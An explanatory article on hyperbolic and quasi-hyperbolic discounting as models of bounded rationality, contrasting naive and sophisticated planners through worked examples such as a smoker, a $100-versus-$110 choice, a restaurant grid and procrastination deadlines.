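# Hyperbolic discounting and short-horizon replanning as models of bounded rationality

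## Setting up the decision problem and choosing a discount function

Hyperbolic discounting and short-horizon replanning model how people with limited foresight or limited self-control choose over time. Economists, psychologists and computer scientists use them as models of bounded rationality, meaning behaviour that makes sense within limits of time, memory and attention but falls short of an ideal planner's. In both models the agent makes a plan, takes one step and then replans, computing a new plan that may contradict the old one. A hyperbolic discounter changes course because the weight it gives a reward shifts as the reward gets closer. A short-horizon planner changes course because it looks only a few steps ahead, and each step reveals something it had not considered.

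Evans, Stuhlmüller, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in the online textbook *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs*, introduce the problem with Fred, who smokes every day. He has tried to quit several times and still wants to. He knows the medical facts and, from experience, what the cravings are like. Suppose that every day he also plans to stop the next day.

If Fred prefers to quit, random error is very unlikely to explain his smoking. In the standard model of random error (softmax, defined below), the worse of two options never has a probability above one half, so thirty smoking days in a row would have a probability of at most (1/2)^30, about one in a billion. Anyone who fits that model to his month will therefore conclude that he prefers smoking. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) warn in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* that a model can predict a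 smoker's behavior well and still be wrong about what he values. Assuming more noise makes the explanation worse, because it implies that Fred behaves erratically in the rest of his life too, and he doesn't.

A false belief doesn't easily explain Fred's smoking either. On that account, he believes for a few minutes each day that smoking is worth it, and stops believing it once he has put the cigarette out. But beliefs in these models change in response to observations. A craving changes what Fred wants, but as the textbook points out, it is not evidence about the world.

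Nineteenth-century economists observed that people give less weight to remote pleasures, and mostly attributed this to weak will or weak imagination, as Ainslie (1975) recounts in *Specious Reward*. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Strotz (1956) asked whether a person who is free to revise a plan will stick to it. He drew a discount curve that falls steeply at first and then flattens, and his illustrations include a person who decides to quit smoking "after the week-end". Ainslie tested pigeons in *Impulse control in pigeons* (1974). Most pecked a key for a small immediate meal on more than 95 per cent of trials, although holding back would have brought a larger one later. Three of the ten learned to peck a different key beforehand that removed the temptation. Laibson (1997), in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, gave economists a version of the curve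 that they could work with algebraically. In *Doing It Now or Later*, O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999) coined the term "present-biased preferences" and compared people who foresee their own changes of mind (sophisticated agents) with people who do not (naive agents). Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman later wrote both kinds of agent as computer programs and used them to infer preferences from choices.

### The decision problem

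The first step in modeling Fred is to write his situation as a sequential decision problem. The state s includes everything about the present that affects what happens next, such as whether he still smokes and how strong his craving is today. An action a is something he can do in that state. The transition function T gives the probability of each possible next state after he acts, and the utility function U(s, a) gives a number for how good it is, by his own standards, to take action a in state s. Together, these form a Markov decision process. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state he might reach.

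The value of an action includes what it leads to. Evans and colleagues write its expected utility as

EU(s, a) = U(s, a) + E[EU(s′, a′)]

where s′ is the next state, a′ is the action the agent will take there, and E averages over both. The formula refers to itself. To value today's cigarette Fred has to value tomorrow's situation, for which he needs the day after, and so on until the problem ends. It also contains a guess, because nobody hands Fred a′. He has to predict his own conduct, and today's cigarette looks nearly harmless if tomorrow he quits.

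Once the agent has these values, it chooses by softmax, so the probability of an action is proportional to exp(α × EU). In the textbook's example, a diner named Tom can go to a French restaurant with an expected utility of 5.3 or an Italian one with 3.2. At α = 0 he is equally likely to choose either. At α = 1 he picks the French restaurant 89 per cent of the time, and as α approaches infinity, that probability approaches 100 per cent. A lower α therefore means more errors, and errors that lose more expected utility are rarer. This suits mistakes like a badly thrown ball or a misjudged sound, but softmax can't make the worse option more likely than the better one, which a model of Fred has to do.

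Often the agent does not know which state it is in. Under this partial observability, it holds a belief p(s), the probability that each possible state s is the true one, and updates it by Bayes' rule when an observation o arrives: p(s|o) is proportional to p(s) × p(o|s). It then averages expected utility over the belief. The simplest example is the bandit problem, named after the slot machine. The agent repeatedly chooses among several options, or "arms", whose payoffs it does not know, and it learns about an arm only by trying it. Each choice yields both a payoff and information, and a good policy gives up some early payoff for information that improves later choices.

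### Bias or bound

Softmax noise does not explain systematic errors, which the textbook divides into cognitive bounds and cognitive biases. A bound is a limit on memory or computing time that any agent would reach on a large enough problem. For example, people cannot memorise a long random string at a glance, and any robot would also fail if the string were long enough. Exact planning in bandit problems is limited in the same way, because the time it takes grows at least exponentially with the size of the problem. A bias is an error that some people make on a problem that a simple program solves easily.

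Time inconsistency is a change, caused only by the passing of time, in how someone ranks two future outcomes. It is classed as a bias in this scheme because choosing between two sums of money on two dates does not strain memory. Planning only a few steps ahead is classed under bounds because a shorter horizon is a general way to save time and memory.

The authors do not insist on the distinction between biases and bounds. They acknowledge in a footnote that many researchers regard biases as products of heuristics, and heuristics as well-tuned shortcuts for minds with little time and memory. On that view, Fred's problem could be a bound. Researchers also dispute whether the hyperbolic curve is a bias, and *Toward an Attentional Model of Time Discounting* (2025) lists several recent attempts to derive it from rational premises, including Bayesian learning. Whatever its standing in psychology,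 the distinction is still useful in programming, because one implements the bias by changing the weights that multiply future utilities in the recursion and the bound by stopping the recursion early.

### Three discount functions

A discount function D(d) gives the weight that the agent puts now on a reward that arrives after a delay d. It enters the recursion as a multiplier:

EU(s, a, d) = D(d) × U(s, a) + E[EU(s′, a′, d + 1)]

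The delay d increases by one with each step the agent imagines and resets to zero when the agent acts. For most discount functions D, this reset is enough to make the agent change its plan.

By default, economists use exponential discounting, D(d) = δ^d with δ between 0 and 1, which is also called geometric discounting in discrete time. It keeps the sum of an endless stream of bounded rewards finite and the planning problem tractable. In *Time Consistent Discounting*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) note that it describes an agent that dies with the same probability at every step and cares about nothing afterwards, and that it matches a fixed rate of interest.

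Exponential discounting can greatly change what a person chooses without making her later preferences conflict with her plan. In the textbook's ski example, a person chooses a resort every year, here for ten years and ignoring the example's third resort. She knows that Tahoe gives her a utility of 1. Chile, which she has never visited, gives 5 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0. If she does not discount, one trip to Chile followed by nine years at whichever resort proved better has an expected total of 13.1, against 10 for Tahoe every year, so she tries Chile. At δ = 0.5 the totals are about 1.9 and 2.0, so she never tries Chile, and a year later she still agrees with that decision.

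Hyperbolic discounting uses D(d) = 1/(1 + kd), where a larger k means steeper discounting. With k = 1, the weight halves over the first day but loses only about 3 per cent between day 30 and day 31. The main reasons to use it are the data from animals and people that led psychologists to the curve, and its simplicity, since one number, k, describes each person. A clinical paper, *Delay discounting correlates with depression but does not predict relapse*, gives this simplicity as the reason for leaving out the extra exponent that some versions include. However, the weights do not add up to a finite total (with k = 1, the sum is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on), so the value of a plan may be infinite in a problem without an end. Lattimore and Hutter mention that raising the denominator to a power slightly above 1 fixes this. The difficulty does not arise in a problem with a deadline.

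Quasi-hyperbolic discounting gives successive periods, starting with the present, the weights 1, βδ, βδ², βδ³ and so on, with β below 1. Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak used the function in 1968 to describe altruism between generations, and Laibson applied it to the conflict between a person's present and future selves. He plots it with β = 0.6 and δ = 0.99, which gives weights of 1, 0.594, 0.588 and 0.582. The weight drops sharply after the present, then falls by only 1% per period. Discounting between future dates is still exponential, and the function keeps most of the convenient algebra of exponential discounting. The single parameter β captures present bias, the extra weight on immediate costs and rewards, so a theorist can vary it while holding long-run patience fixed. When β = 1, the function is exponential.

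Ainslie (2012), in *"Eyes Open" Self Control*, argues that behavioural economists settled on the quasi-hyperbolic form more because it keeps their mathematics tractable than because it fits experience. The form also places the whole bias on the current period, so the modeller has to decide whether a period is an hour, a day or a month, and the predictions change with that choice. Observing reversals in someone's choices is not enough to show that they discount quasi-hyperbolically. *Competitive Credit and Present Bias* (2026) obtains the same reversals from a model in which the agent's discounting is random, with the quasi-hyperbolic form as a limiting case.

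Which discount function fits best depends on how one penalises a model for flexibility. *Theory as Data Compression* (Cueva, 2026) reanalyses an experiment published by Abdellaoui, Attema and Bleichrodt in 2010, in which aggregate choices show decreasing impatience, the pattern a hyperbola produces. Cueva compared exponential discounting with a two-parameter hyperbola and with "constant sensitivity", another two-parameter function that can also accommodate increasing impatience. The usual selection criteria favoured constant sensitivity because it fit marginally better. Cueva also applied the Minimum Description Length principle, which dates back to work Jorma Rissanen published in 1978 and penalises a model for the range of data it could have fitted. By that standard, the hyperbola did best. This is decent support for the hyperbolic family, but it does not settle how well the one-parameter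 curve performs, and Cueva did not test the quasi-hyperbolic function.

Some results favour an exponential over a hyperbola. *Cortico-striatal beta oscillations as a reward-related signal* reports a task that offered 10 microlitres at once or 30 microlitres after at most 20 seconds. Fitted to those choices, the exponential scored 2387 on the Akaike criterion and the hyperbola 2452, where lower is better. These delays are far shorter than the thirty days of the usual questionnaire, so I would not call this a refutation for human planning, but it is evidence against treating the hyperbola as a law that holds at every scale.

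The choice of discount function matters less than it might seem for a program that plans step by step, because D(d) is one line of code that can be replaced with any other function. The textbook uses the hyperbola because it is simple and well studied.

### The $100 and the $110

Most people offered a choice between $100 after 30 days and $110 after 31 days choose the $110. On the thirtieth day, when the $100 is available immediately, a significant proportion of them switch to it. The table gives the present values of the $100 and the $110, in that order, on four different days, for an agent whose utility is proportional to money.

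| Day of evaluation | Exponential, δ = 0.95 | Hyperbolic, k = 1 | Quasi-hyperbolic, β = 0.8, δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $21.46 / $22.43 | $3.23 / $3.44 | $80 / $88 |
| 21 | $63.02 / $65.86 | $10.00 / $10.00 | $80 / $88 |
| 29 | $95.00 / $99.28 | $50.00 / $36.67 | $80 / $88 |
| 30 | $100.00 / $104.50 | $100.00 / $55.00 | $100 / $88 |

The exponential discounter's values rise nearly fivefold over the month, and at every date the $110 is worth 4.5 per cent more than the $100. An impatient exponential discounter, with δ = 0.5, would want the $100 on all four days, so its preferences would also be consistent.

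For the hyperbolic discounter, the two sums are worth the same when 100/(1 + d) = 110/(2 + d), which gives d = 9. The earlier reward is nine days away on day 21, so the agent switches then from preferring the $110 to preferring the $100. For other values of k, the tie comes at d = 10 − 1/k. The agent never switches if k is below 0.1, and however large k becomes, the switch always comes less than ten days before the $100 is due. A person who gave up the $110 two weeks in advance would therefore be evidence against the model at any k, unless noise or the utility of money explained the choice.

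The quasi-hyperbolic agent with β = 0.8 and δ = 1 prefers the $110 for longer than the hyperbolic agent does. Through day 29, both sums lie in the future, so β reduces each by a fifth and the agent prefers the larger, valued at $88 against $80. *Function-coherent gambles* (2025) describes the general mechanism, in which β cancels out of the comparison when both options lie in the future. On day 30 the $100 is immediate and no longer discounted, so the agent switches to it over the $110, which is still valued at $88. An experimenter could tell the two agents apart by asking for a binding choice on day 25, when the hyperbolic agent would take the $100 and the quasi-hyperbolic agent the $110.

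Costs work the same way, with the signs reversed. O'Donoghue and Rabin offer a choice, made on 1 February, between seven hours of unpleasant work on 1 April and eight hours on 15 April. They say that virtually everyone would choose the seven hours, but that most of us would put the work off when 1 April came. With the same β and δ, the discounted costs in February are 5.6 hours for the earlier date and 6.4 for the later one. On 1 April the seven hours count in full, while the later eight still count as 6.4, so the person postpones the work.

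### Which discount functions keep a plan intact

An agent choosing between a reward r₁ at delay d and a larger reward r₂ one day later prefers to wait exactly when D(d + 1)/D(d) is greater than r₁/r₂. In the example, r₁/r₂ stays at 100/110, or about 0.909, as d shrinks. An exponential discounter's ratio equals δ at every delay, so its preference never changes. The hyperbolic ratio with k = 1 falls from 31/32, about 0.969, at thirty days to 10/11, exactly the threshold, at nine days and 1/2 at zero. The hyperbolic discounter therefore prefers to wait when the earlier reward is more than nine days away, but prefers the earlier reward when it is closer than that. The quasi-hyperbolic ratio in the example is 1 at every delay except zero, where it drops below the threshold to 0.8.

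Conversely, if the ratio is the same number δ at every delay and D(0) = 1, then D(1) = δ, D(2) = δ² and so on, so the function must be exponential. The weight over a long delay is then the product of the weights over its parts. A hyperbola lacks this property, and *On Time-Consistent Solution to Time-Inconsistent Linear-Quadratic Optimal Control of Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (2017) notes that Bellman's principle of optimality fails as a result. Under this principle, the remainder of an optimal plan is optimal from the point where it starts. Programmers rely on it whenever they solve a long problem backwards from its end.

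Strotz proved the general result in continuous time. His consumer has a fixed stock to use up by some final date and faces no risk. At time τ, the consumer maximises the integral of λ(t − τ) × u(C(t), t), where C(t) is consumption at date t and λ is the discount function. The best plan equalises discounted marginal utility across all dates. When the consumer reconsiders later, λ is measured from the new date, and the consumer keeps the old plan only if λ falls at the same proportional rate at every distance t − τ. λ must therefore be exponential, which Strotz called the "harmony case". He then allowed any u and constraints, however complicated, provided they do not depend on the evaluation date τ except by taking past choices as given.

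The assumption that λ depends only on distance in time is important. Strotz illustrates this with champagne on 26 September. If I care about that date because it is my birthday, the weight I give it stays the same as it approaches, and no conflict arises. If I care less about it only because it is months away, the weight will grow, and whether my plan holds depends on how much it grows in proportion to the weights on other dates.

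Lattimore and Hutter drop the assumption that the weights depend on distance alone. Their agent may have a different list of weights at each age, like a person who grows less short-sighted over the years. They prove that such an agent is time-consistent if and only if, for each later time k, its weights on the remaining dates are a constant multiple of the weights it gave those dates at the start. To see why consistency requires this, suppose the agent must choose between a reward at one date and another at a later date, with sizes that make it exactly indifferent at the start. An agent that agrees with its earlier self in every problem must still be indifferent at time k, so its weights on the two dates must have the same ratio as at the start.

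The theorem assumes discrete time, finitely many actions and observations, rewards between 0 and 1, and an expected value of the remaining future that shrinks towards zero. Weights with a finite sum always meet the last condition, but hyperbolic weights meet it only if the rewards themselves shrink towards zero. "Consistent" means consistent in every possible environment, so an inconsistent agent may never face a choice that reveals its inconsistency.

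If the weights depend only on distance in time, geometric discounting is the only consistent case, which is Strotz's result in discrete time. Without that restriction, other cases are consistent too. For example, an agent that cares equally about everything up to a fixed date m, and about nothing afterwards, never revises its plan. Short-horizon models instead use an agent that always cares about the next H steps. This agent is inconsistent and has to replan because its cut-off moves forward with time.

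*Time-consistent stopping under decreasing impatience* (2015) treats quitting smoking as a stopping problem. A smoker whose date of death is fixed can quit at any time before then, bear a cost that varies randomly over time, and die peacefully. Alternatively, he can never quit, bear no cost until the end, and die painfully. Under exponential discounting, the quitting time he calculates as best today is still best when he recalculates later. Under other discount functions, his answer generally changes, even though he has learned nothing that his original plan didn't allow for.

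A person can reverse a choice without having a hyperbolic discount function, because their tastes may change with the calendar date. Inferring an exponential discount function from time consistency requires an assumption that the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, following the economist Yoram Halevy, calls invariance: if today you prefer one reward in n days to another in m days, you will have the same preference, over the same delays, at any later date. Halevy's experiments in *Time Consistency* (2015) measured invariance separately from stationarity, which requires that adding the same delay to both options does not change the preference between them. At least half of his subjects were time-consistent. About half of the rest had stationary preferences, so no function of delay alone can reproduce their reversals.

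## Specifying what the agent believes about its future choices

A discount function is enough to predict a single choice, such as whether someone takes $100 today or $110 tomorrow. When one choice leads to another, the prediction also depends on what the agent expects to do next, because that affects the value of acting now. Suppose a hyperbolic discounter with k = 1 per day will choose between $100 on day 30 and $110 on day 31, and on day 0 someone offers to bind it to taking the $110. A sophisticated agent knows that it would otherwise take the $100, so it would pay up to 21 cents for the binding, the difference between the present values of the $110 ($3.44) and the $100 ($3.23). A naive agent with the same discount function would pay nothing, since it expects to wait anyway. After day 21 both agents prefer the $100, so neither would pay.

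Strotz and later Robert Pollak set out both assumptions about self-prediction. Most economists who later modelled time inconsistency assumed sophistication, which fits their usual premise that people have rational expectations. O'Donoghue and Rabin warned that such models mix the effects of present bias with the effects of foreseeing it, and that the second can outweigh the first.

### The recursion with a delay

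Evans and colleagues define the agent with two functions that call each other. C gives the probability of action a in state s at delay d, and EU gives the action's expected utility:

C(a; s, d) ∝ exp(α × EU(s, a, d))

EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a)/(1 + kd) + E[EU(s′, a′, d + 1)]

The next state s′ comes from the transition function. The next action a′ comes from C, with a different delay for each kind of agent:

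- Naive: a′ ~ C(s′, d + 1)
- Sophisticated: a′ ~ C(s′, 0)

Whenever the agent really acts, d = 0.

The first line applies the softmax rule at every delay the agent imagines, and the second is the earlier recursion with a hyperbolic discount function. Both agents value what follows at delay d + 1. The sophisticated agent is as impatient as the naive one and differs only in how it predicts a′.

With k = 1, an agent at d = 0 imagines arriving at s′, where it could have one reward at once or another a step later. The naive agent predicts its choice there using its current weights, 1/2 and 1/3, so the later reward counts two thirds as much as the earlier one. On arrival, the weights will be 1 and 1/2, so the later reward will count only half as much. The sophisticated agent predicts its choice using 1 and 1/2, then uses 1/2 and 1/3 to decide how much it cares now about the outcome.

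Without noise, the naive agent in effect finds the best complete plan by today's weights, takes the first step and discards the rest. It never learns from this, because the recursion doesn't compare yesterday's prediction with today's choice.

The program for the naive agent is about twenty lines long. The function agent gets each action's value by calling a second function, expUtility, and weights the action by the exponential of α times that value. In a final state, expUtility returns zero. Otherwise it computes the discounted utility, draws the next state, draws the next action by calling agent with the delay increased by one, and calls itself on the result. Changing the delay to 0 only in that call to agent makes the agent sophisticated. If the agent is unsure which state it is in, the program uses a belief in place of the state, and the same change makes the agent sophisticated.

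As a side effect of these equations, a naive agent with a low α predicts that its future choices will be more random than they will be. Discounting shrinks the differences between expected utilities, and softmax turns smaller differences into more random choices. With α = 2, an agent choosing between immediate rewards picks an option that is better by one unit of utility 88 per cent of the time. When it imagines the same choice nine steps ahead with k = 1, it predicts that it will pick that option only 55 per cent of the time. An exponential discounter would also mispredict itself in this way. Many of the programs in the textbook set α to 1,000, which makes the effect negligible.

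### The restaurant grid

In the textbook's main example, Bob leaves work and looks for dinner in a small grid of streets, where he cannot turn back. A donut chain has two identical branches. Donut South is four steps from his starting point and Donut North is five. A vegetarian restaurant is seven steps away by the direct street, which runs past Donut North, or nine by a detour to the east. The grid also has a noodle shop. Each restaurant gives a reward on arrival, for the taste of the food, and another one step later, for how Bob feels after the meal.

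A naive Bob walks up the direct street and ends up at Donut North, while a sophisticated Bob with the same utilities and discount function takes the detour and eats at the vegetarian restaurant.

Finding utilities that produce both routes is an exercise in the textbook. One solution, with k = 1 and negligible disutility from walking, assigns donuts a utility of 10 on arrival and −10 afterwards, vegetarian food −10 on arrival and 20 afterwards, and noodles 0 at both times. The table shows the value of each destination from three points on the way.

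| Bob's position | Donut South | Donut North | Vegetarian, direct | Vegetarian, detour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.97 | 0.82 |
| Junction with the detour | – | 0.50 | 1.19 | 0.97 |
| Next to Donut North | – | 1.67 | 1.50 | – |

At the start and at the junction, the direct route to the vegetarian restaurant has the highest value, so the naive agent takes it. When the agent is next to Donut North, the pleasure of the donut is one step away and counts for half its full value, while the benefit of the vegetarian meal is still four steps away. The agent now prefers the donut, 1.67 to 1.50. The sophisticated agent foresees this change, so at the junction it ignores the 1.19 for reaching the vegetarian restaurant directly, which it knows it would not do, and compares the 0.50 it would get from the direct street with the 0.97 from the detour.

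Small changes alter the result. If the later reward from the vegetarian meal were 21 instead of 20, both agents would prefer that meal even when next to Donut North, by 1.70 to 1.67, and would take the direct street. If the detour were closed, the sophisticated agent would expect to give in at Donut North and would go to Donut South instead, which is nearer. Evans and colleagues describe the same two possibilities for a sophisticated agent that cannot avoid the temptation.

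A time-consistent agent without noise would take neither route. It would not walk past a junction with a nearer branch of the same chain to eat at a farther one, or take a nine-step route to a place seven steps away. This makes the grid useful for inferring what someone wants from where they walk.

### A five-day deadline

Temptation depends on location in the grid, but only on time in the textbook's procrastination problem. Each day the agent either works or waits, and it cannot work after the deadline. Suppose there are five days, k = 1 and no noise. Working reduces the agent's utility by 1 on the day it works. The reward arrives one day later and is 2.6 if the agent works on day 1, falling by 0.1 for each day it waits.

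An undiscounted agent works on day 1, for a total of 1.6, because each day of delay lowers its total by 0.1. For the hyperbolic discounters, working today is worth −1 plus half the reward, and working tomorrow is worth −1/2 plus a third of a slightly smaller reward. Each row of the table gives values as the agent sees them on that day.

| Day | Work today | Naive agent expects, if it waits | Sophisticated agent expects, if it waits |
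|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | work on day 2: 0.333 | work on day 2: 0.333 |
| 2 | 0.250 | work on day 3: 0.300 | work on day 5: 0.190 |
| 3 | 0.200 | work on day 4: 0.267 | work on day 5: 0.217 |
| 4 | 0.150 | work on day 5: 0.233 | work on day 5: 0.233 |
| 5 | 0.100 | never work: 0 | never work: 0 |

On each day from 1 to 4, working tomorrow looks better to the naive agent than working today, so it waits. On day 5 it works because the only alternative is not working at all.

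The sophisticated agent's column must be filled in from the bottom. On day 5 the agent would work, so on day 4 it would wait. On day 3 it would also wait, knowing that it would then not work until day 5. On day 2, waiting would delay the work by three days, which is worth only 0.190 compared with 0.250 for working at once, so the agent works. On day 1 it knows it will work on day 2, so it puts the work off until then. Foresight limits the delay to one day but does not remove the bias that causes it.

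With these costs, the naive agent puts the task off until day 5 and then does it only if the initial reward is between 2.4 and 2.8. If the reward is above 2.8, it does the task immediately. If the reward is between 1.9 and 2.4, it plans each day through day 4 to work the next day, and then lets the deadline pass.

In *Procrastination, Self-Imposed Deadlines and Other Commitment Devices*, Hyndman and Bisin (2020) solve a continuous-time deadline problem in which the cost of effort fluctuates randomly. The agent waits until the cost falls below a threshold. They find that sophisticated hyperbolic discounters act exactly like time-consistent people who get a smaller reward for the task. An observer who saw only when the hyperbolic discounters worked could mistake their present bias for a lack of interest.

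### When foresight makes the agent give in sooner

Foresight helps in the deadline problem, where the cost comes first, but O'Donoghue and Rabin show that it can hurt when the reward comes first. They study an activity that a person must do exactly once within a fixed number of periods, choosing in each period only whether to do it now. Their agents discount quasi-hyperbolically, and in the examples β = 1/2 and δ = 1, so any future cost or reward counts half as much as an immediate one.

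A cinema shows one film each Saturday for four weeks, starting this Saturday. A person values the films at 3, 5, 8 and 13, in that order. In one version of the example, she has to miss one film to write a report, whose reward comes later and is the same whichever Saturday she writes it. In the other, she has a coupon for one film and can't afford any others.

| | Time-consistent | Naive | Sophisticated |
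|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the report on Saturday | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Uses the coupon on Saturday | 4 | 3 | 1 |

The report works like the deadline problem. On the first Saturday, the naive person compares missing a film worth 3 now with missing one worth 5 next week, which counts as 2.5, and puts the report off. She puts it off again on the next two Saturdays, when she compares 5 with 4 and then 8 with 6.5, so she misses the best film, worth 13. The sophisticated person sees that she would put the report off on the third Saturday. On the second, she therefore compares missing a film worth 5 now with missing the one worth 13 in two weeks, which counts as 6.5, and writes the report.

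With the coupon, the naive person waits through the first two Saturdays because she expects to see the best film, and half of 13 is more than 3 or 5. On the third Saturday she sees the great film instead, since 8 is more than 6.5. The sophisticated person foresees on the second Saturday that she would not wait for the best film. She would then be choosing between the good film, worth 5, and the great film, which counts as 4 because it is a week away, so she would see the good one. She knows this on the first Saturday too, so she compares 3 with half of 5 and uses the coupon on the mediocre film. The naive person's mistaken belief that she will see the best film helps her hold out for a better film than the sophisticated person sees. The paper compares the sophisticated person's reasoning to the unravelling of cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma that is repeated a known number of times.

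They prove two general results for activities done once. A naive person never acts earlier than a time-consistent one if the costs are immediate, and never acts later if the rewards are immediate. A sophisticated person never acts later than a naive one with the same preferences, whether the costs or the rewards are immediate, because she is rightly more pessimistic about what waiting will bring.

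However, there is no such simple rule for comparing sophisticated people with time-consistent ones. Suppose someone must write a paper on Friday night, Saturday or Sunday. The paper is worth 12 if she writes it on Friday and 18 otherwise, and the televised sport she would miss is worth 3, 8 and 13 on the three days. A time-consistent person writes on Saturday. A sophisticated person with β = 1/2 knows that on Saturday she would put it off until Sunday. On Friday, she values writing that day at 6 − 3 = 3 and writing on Sunday at half of 5, or 2.5. She therefore writes on Friday, a day earlier than the time-consistent person, so finishing early does not necessarily indicate patience.

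The ranking of naive and sophisticated people also no longer holds when they must do the activity twice. With immediate rewards of 6, 11 and 21 in three periods and β = 1/2, a naive person does the activity in the first two periods. A sophisticated person skips the first because she knows that if she took the 6, she would use her one remaining activity in period 2 to get the 11. Waiting commits her to collecting the 21, because she then has two activities left and only two periods in which to do them.

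Freeman (2016), in *Revealing Sophistication and Naïveté from Procrastination*, uses the role of beliefs to tell the types apart. He shows that adding an opportunity that a person does not use can make only a naive person finish later and only a sophisticated person finish earlier. In the film example, suppose the report can be written only on the first or third Saturday. Both people write it on the first, because losing 3 now is better than losing 8 later. If the second Saturday becomes available, the naive person plans to write then but puts it off until the third, while the sophisticated person still writes on the first. Now suppose the coupon is valid only on the second and fourth Saturdays. Both people wait until the fourth for the best film. If the coupon becomes valid on the third as well, the sophisticated person expects to give in then, and so uses it on the second.

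### Perception-perfect strategies and partial naivete

The word "plan" is ambiguous for people like these, because what they intend and what they do differ. O'Donoghue and Rabin therefore use the term "perception-perfect strategy" for a strategy in which the person chooses the best action in every period, given her current preferences and her beliefs about what she will do later. A strategy lists an action for every period, including periods she will never reach with the task still undone. The sophisticated report-writer's strategy is to wait, write, wait, write. She finishes the report in the second period because she expects that she would otherwise wait in the third.

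A time-consistent or naive person acts if the current period is the best of those remaining by her present weights. A sophisticated person acts if the current period is better than the next one in which she would actually act. The second rule is the quasi-hyperbolic counterpart of drawing a′ from C(s′, 0).

Most people are probably neither fully sophisticated nor fully naive. In *Choice and Procrastination*, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2000) add a third parameter, β̂, the person's belief about her future β. A sophisticated agent has β̂ = β, a naive one has β̂ = 1, and a partially naive one has β̂ between β and 1. To find her behaviour, the modeller first computes what a sophisticated agent with bias β̂ would do in every later period, then lets the person choose today's action with her true β, taking that prediction as given. The modeller repeats the second step for each new day.

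The agent's beliefs must be consistent in two ways. Each predicted action must be the best one for the self who takes it, given the actions predicted after it. And the prediction for a given date must not change as the date approaches. Without the second condition, someone could delay on Monday because she expects to act on Tuesday to prevent a delay on Wednesday, then delay on Tuesday because she now expects to act on Wednesday. The model also makes her certain of β̂ and never lets her correct it. The paper acknowledges that people probably learn something from their failures, but suggests that the learning is slow and does not carry over from one task to the next.

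A small change in β̂ can change behaviour abruptly. In the report example, with a true β of 0.5, a person who believes her β will be 0.6 writes on the second Saturday, like a fully sophisticated person. At 0.63 she writes on the fourth, like a fully naive one. At 0.62 she expects to skip the second Saturday and write on the third, at a cost of 8. Her true β halves that to 4, which is still more than the cost of 3 for writing now. Her mistaken belief therefore leads her to write the report on the first Saturday, as her long-run self would want.

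If there is no deadline, a small misjudgment can cause endless delay. Consider a task that lowers utility by 10 once and then raises it by 1 every day from the next day on, for a person with β = 0.8 and a δ close enough to 1 to ignore over a few days. Putting the task off makes the loss of 10 feel smaller by 2, but for each day of delay she gives up a benefit she values at 0.8. She will therefore tolerate a delay of two days but not three.

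A sophisticated person does this task within three days, because if she expected a longer delay she would do it at once. Now suppose she believes that her future β will be 0.9, when it will actually be 0.8. A person with a β of 0.9 would tolerate a delay of only one day, so she expects her future selves to do the task on every second day. The next such day is always at most two days away, which is a delay she can accept, so she waits every day and never does the task. In this example, any belief above about 0.83 has the same effect.

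O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that, for any given task that is worth doing at once rather than never, a person close enough to full sophistication will eventually do it. But they also prove that if her belief about her future present bias, β̂, is even slightly above the true β, there is some task she will put off forever. Economists who treat full sophistication as a harmless approximation therefore risk missing the procrastination they want to explain.

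### Backward induction, and problems that never end

For a finite problem, the programmer starts at the last step, finds what the agent will do there in each state, and moves back one step at a time, as in the table for the five-day deadline. This works even though Bellman's principle fails for these agents, because the day-2 self, for example, must take the choices on days 3 to 5 as given, even if it would prefer different ones. The result is a prediction of what the sophisticated agent will do, which may differ from the plan any of its selves would have preferred.

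The program would be far too slow if written directly as a recursion. In the textbook's example, an agent on a line can step left, step right or stay put. Three two-step paths end at the starting point, and the plain recursion solves the rest of the problem separately for each. The number of paths is 3 to the power of the number of steps, or 2,187 for seven steps. Memoization, which stores each result the first time and looks it up afterwards, makes the running time polynomial in the number of states and steps. A discounting agent has to store somewhat more, because the value of an action also depends on the delay.

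Without a last step, the modeller cannot use backward induction. Instead, the sophisticated agent's successive selves are treated as players in a game, each choosing one action and taking the others' strategies as given, and the modeller looks for an equilibrium in which no self gains by deviating. The task that costs 10 has several equilibria. If the person has not already done the task, she might do it on days 1, 4, 7 and so on, or on days 2, 5, 8, or on days 3, 6, 9. Each pattern is self-fulfilling, and her preferences do not determine which one she follows.

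O'Donoghue and Rabin note that a final date, however distant, removes the ambiguity. If the last opportunity is on day 30, counting back in threes shows that she does the task on day 3. With a last opportunity on day 31 she does it on day 1, and with one on day 32 she does it on day 2. The prediction is unique, but it depends on a detail that probably has no influence on a real person. Benthall and Lujan (2026), in *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes*, describe a worse case from macroeconomics, in which Krusell and Smith put quasi-hyperbolic discounting into a standard growth model and found a continuum of equilibria. Harris and Laibson proved that an equilibrium exists for a consumption problem, but existence does not guarantee uniqueness.

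Requiring the person's choice to depend only on whether the task is still undone would avoid the arbitrary calendar, but it leaves no equilibrium without randomness. Today's self prefers to leave the task to tomorrow's if later selves always do it at the first chance, and does it now if they never do it. In the only equilibrium of this kind, she does the task with probability 0.4 each day, so that the expected delay from waiting is 2.5 days and she is indifferent between waiting and doing it now. O'Donoghue and Rabin exclude such strategies, partly because they do not arise when there is a distant final date.

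*Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization* (Cao and Wang, 2026) gives the agent a small bonus, with weight λ, for choosing unpredictably. Its choice probabilities then take the softmax form, with λ in the role of 1/α. The agents of Evans and colleagues, by contrast, choose noisily without valuing the noise. Cao and Wang prove that the game with the bonus has an equilibrium even if there are infinitely many states (as many as the whole numbers) and rewards have no upper limit. As λ shrinks to zero, a sequence of these equilibria approaches an equilibrium of the original game, in which the agent may still choose randomly.

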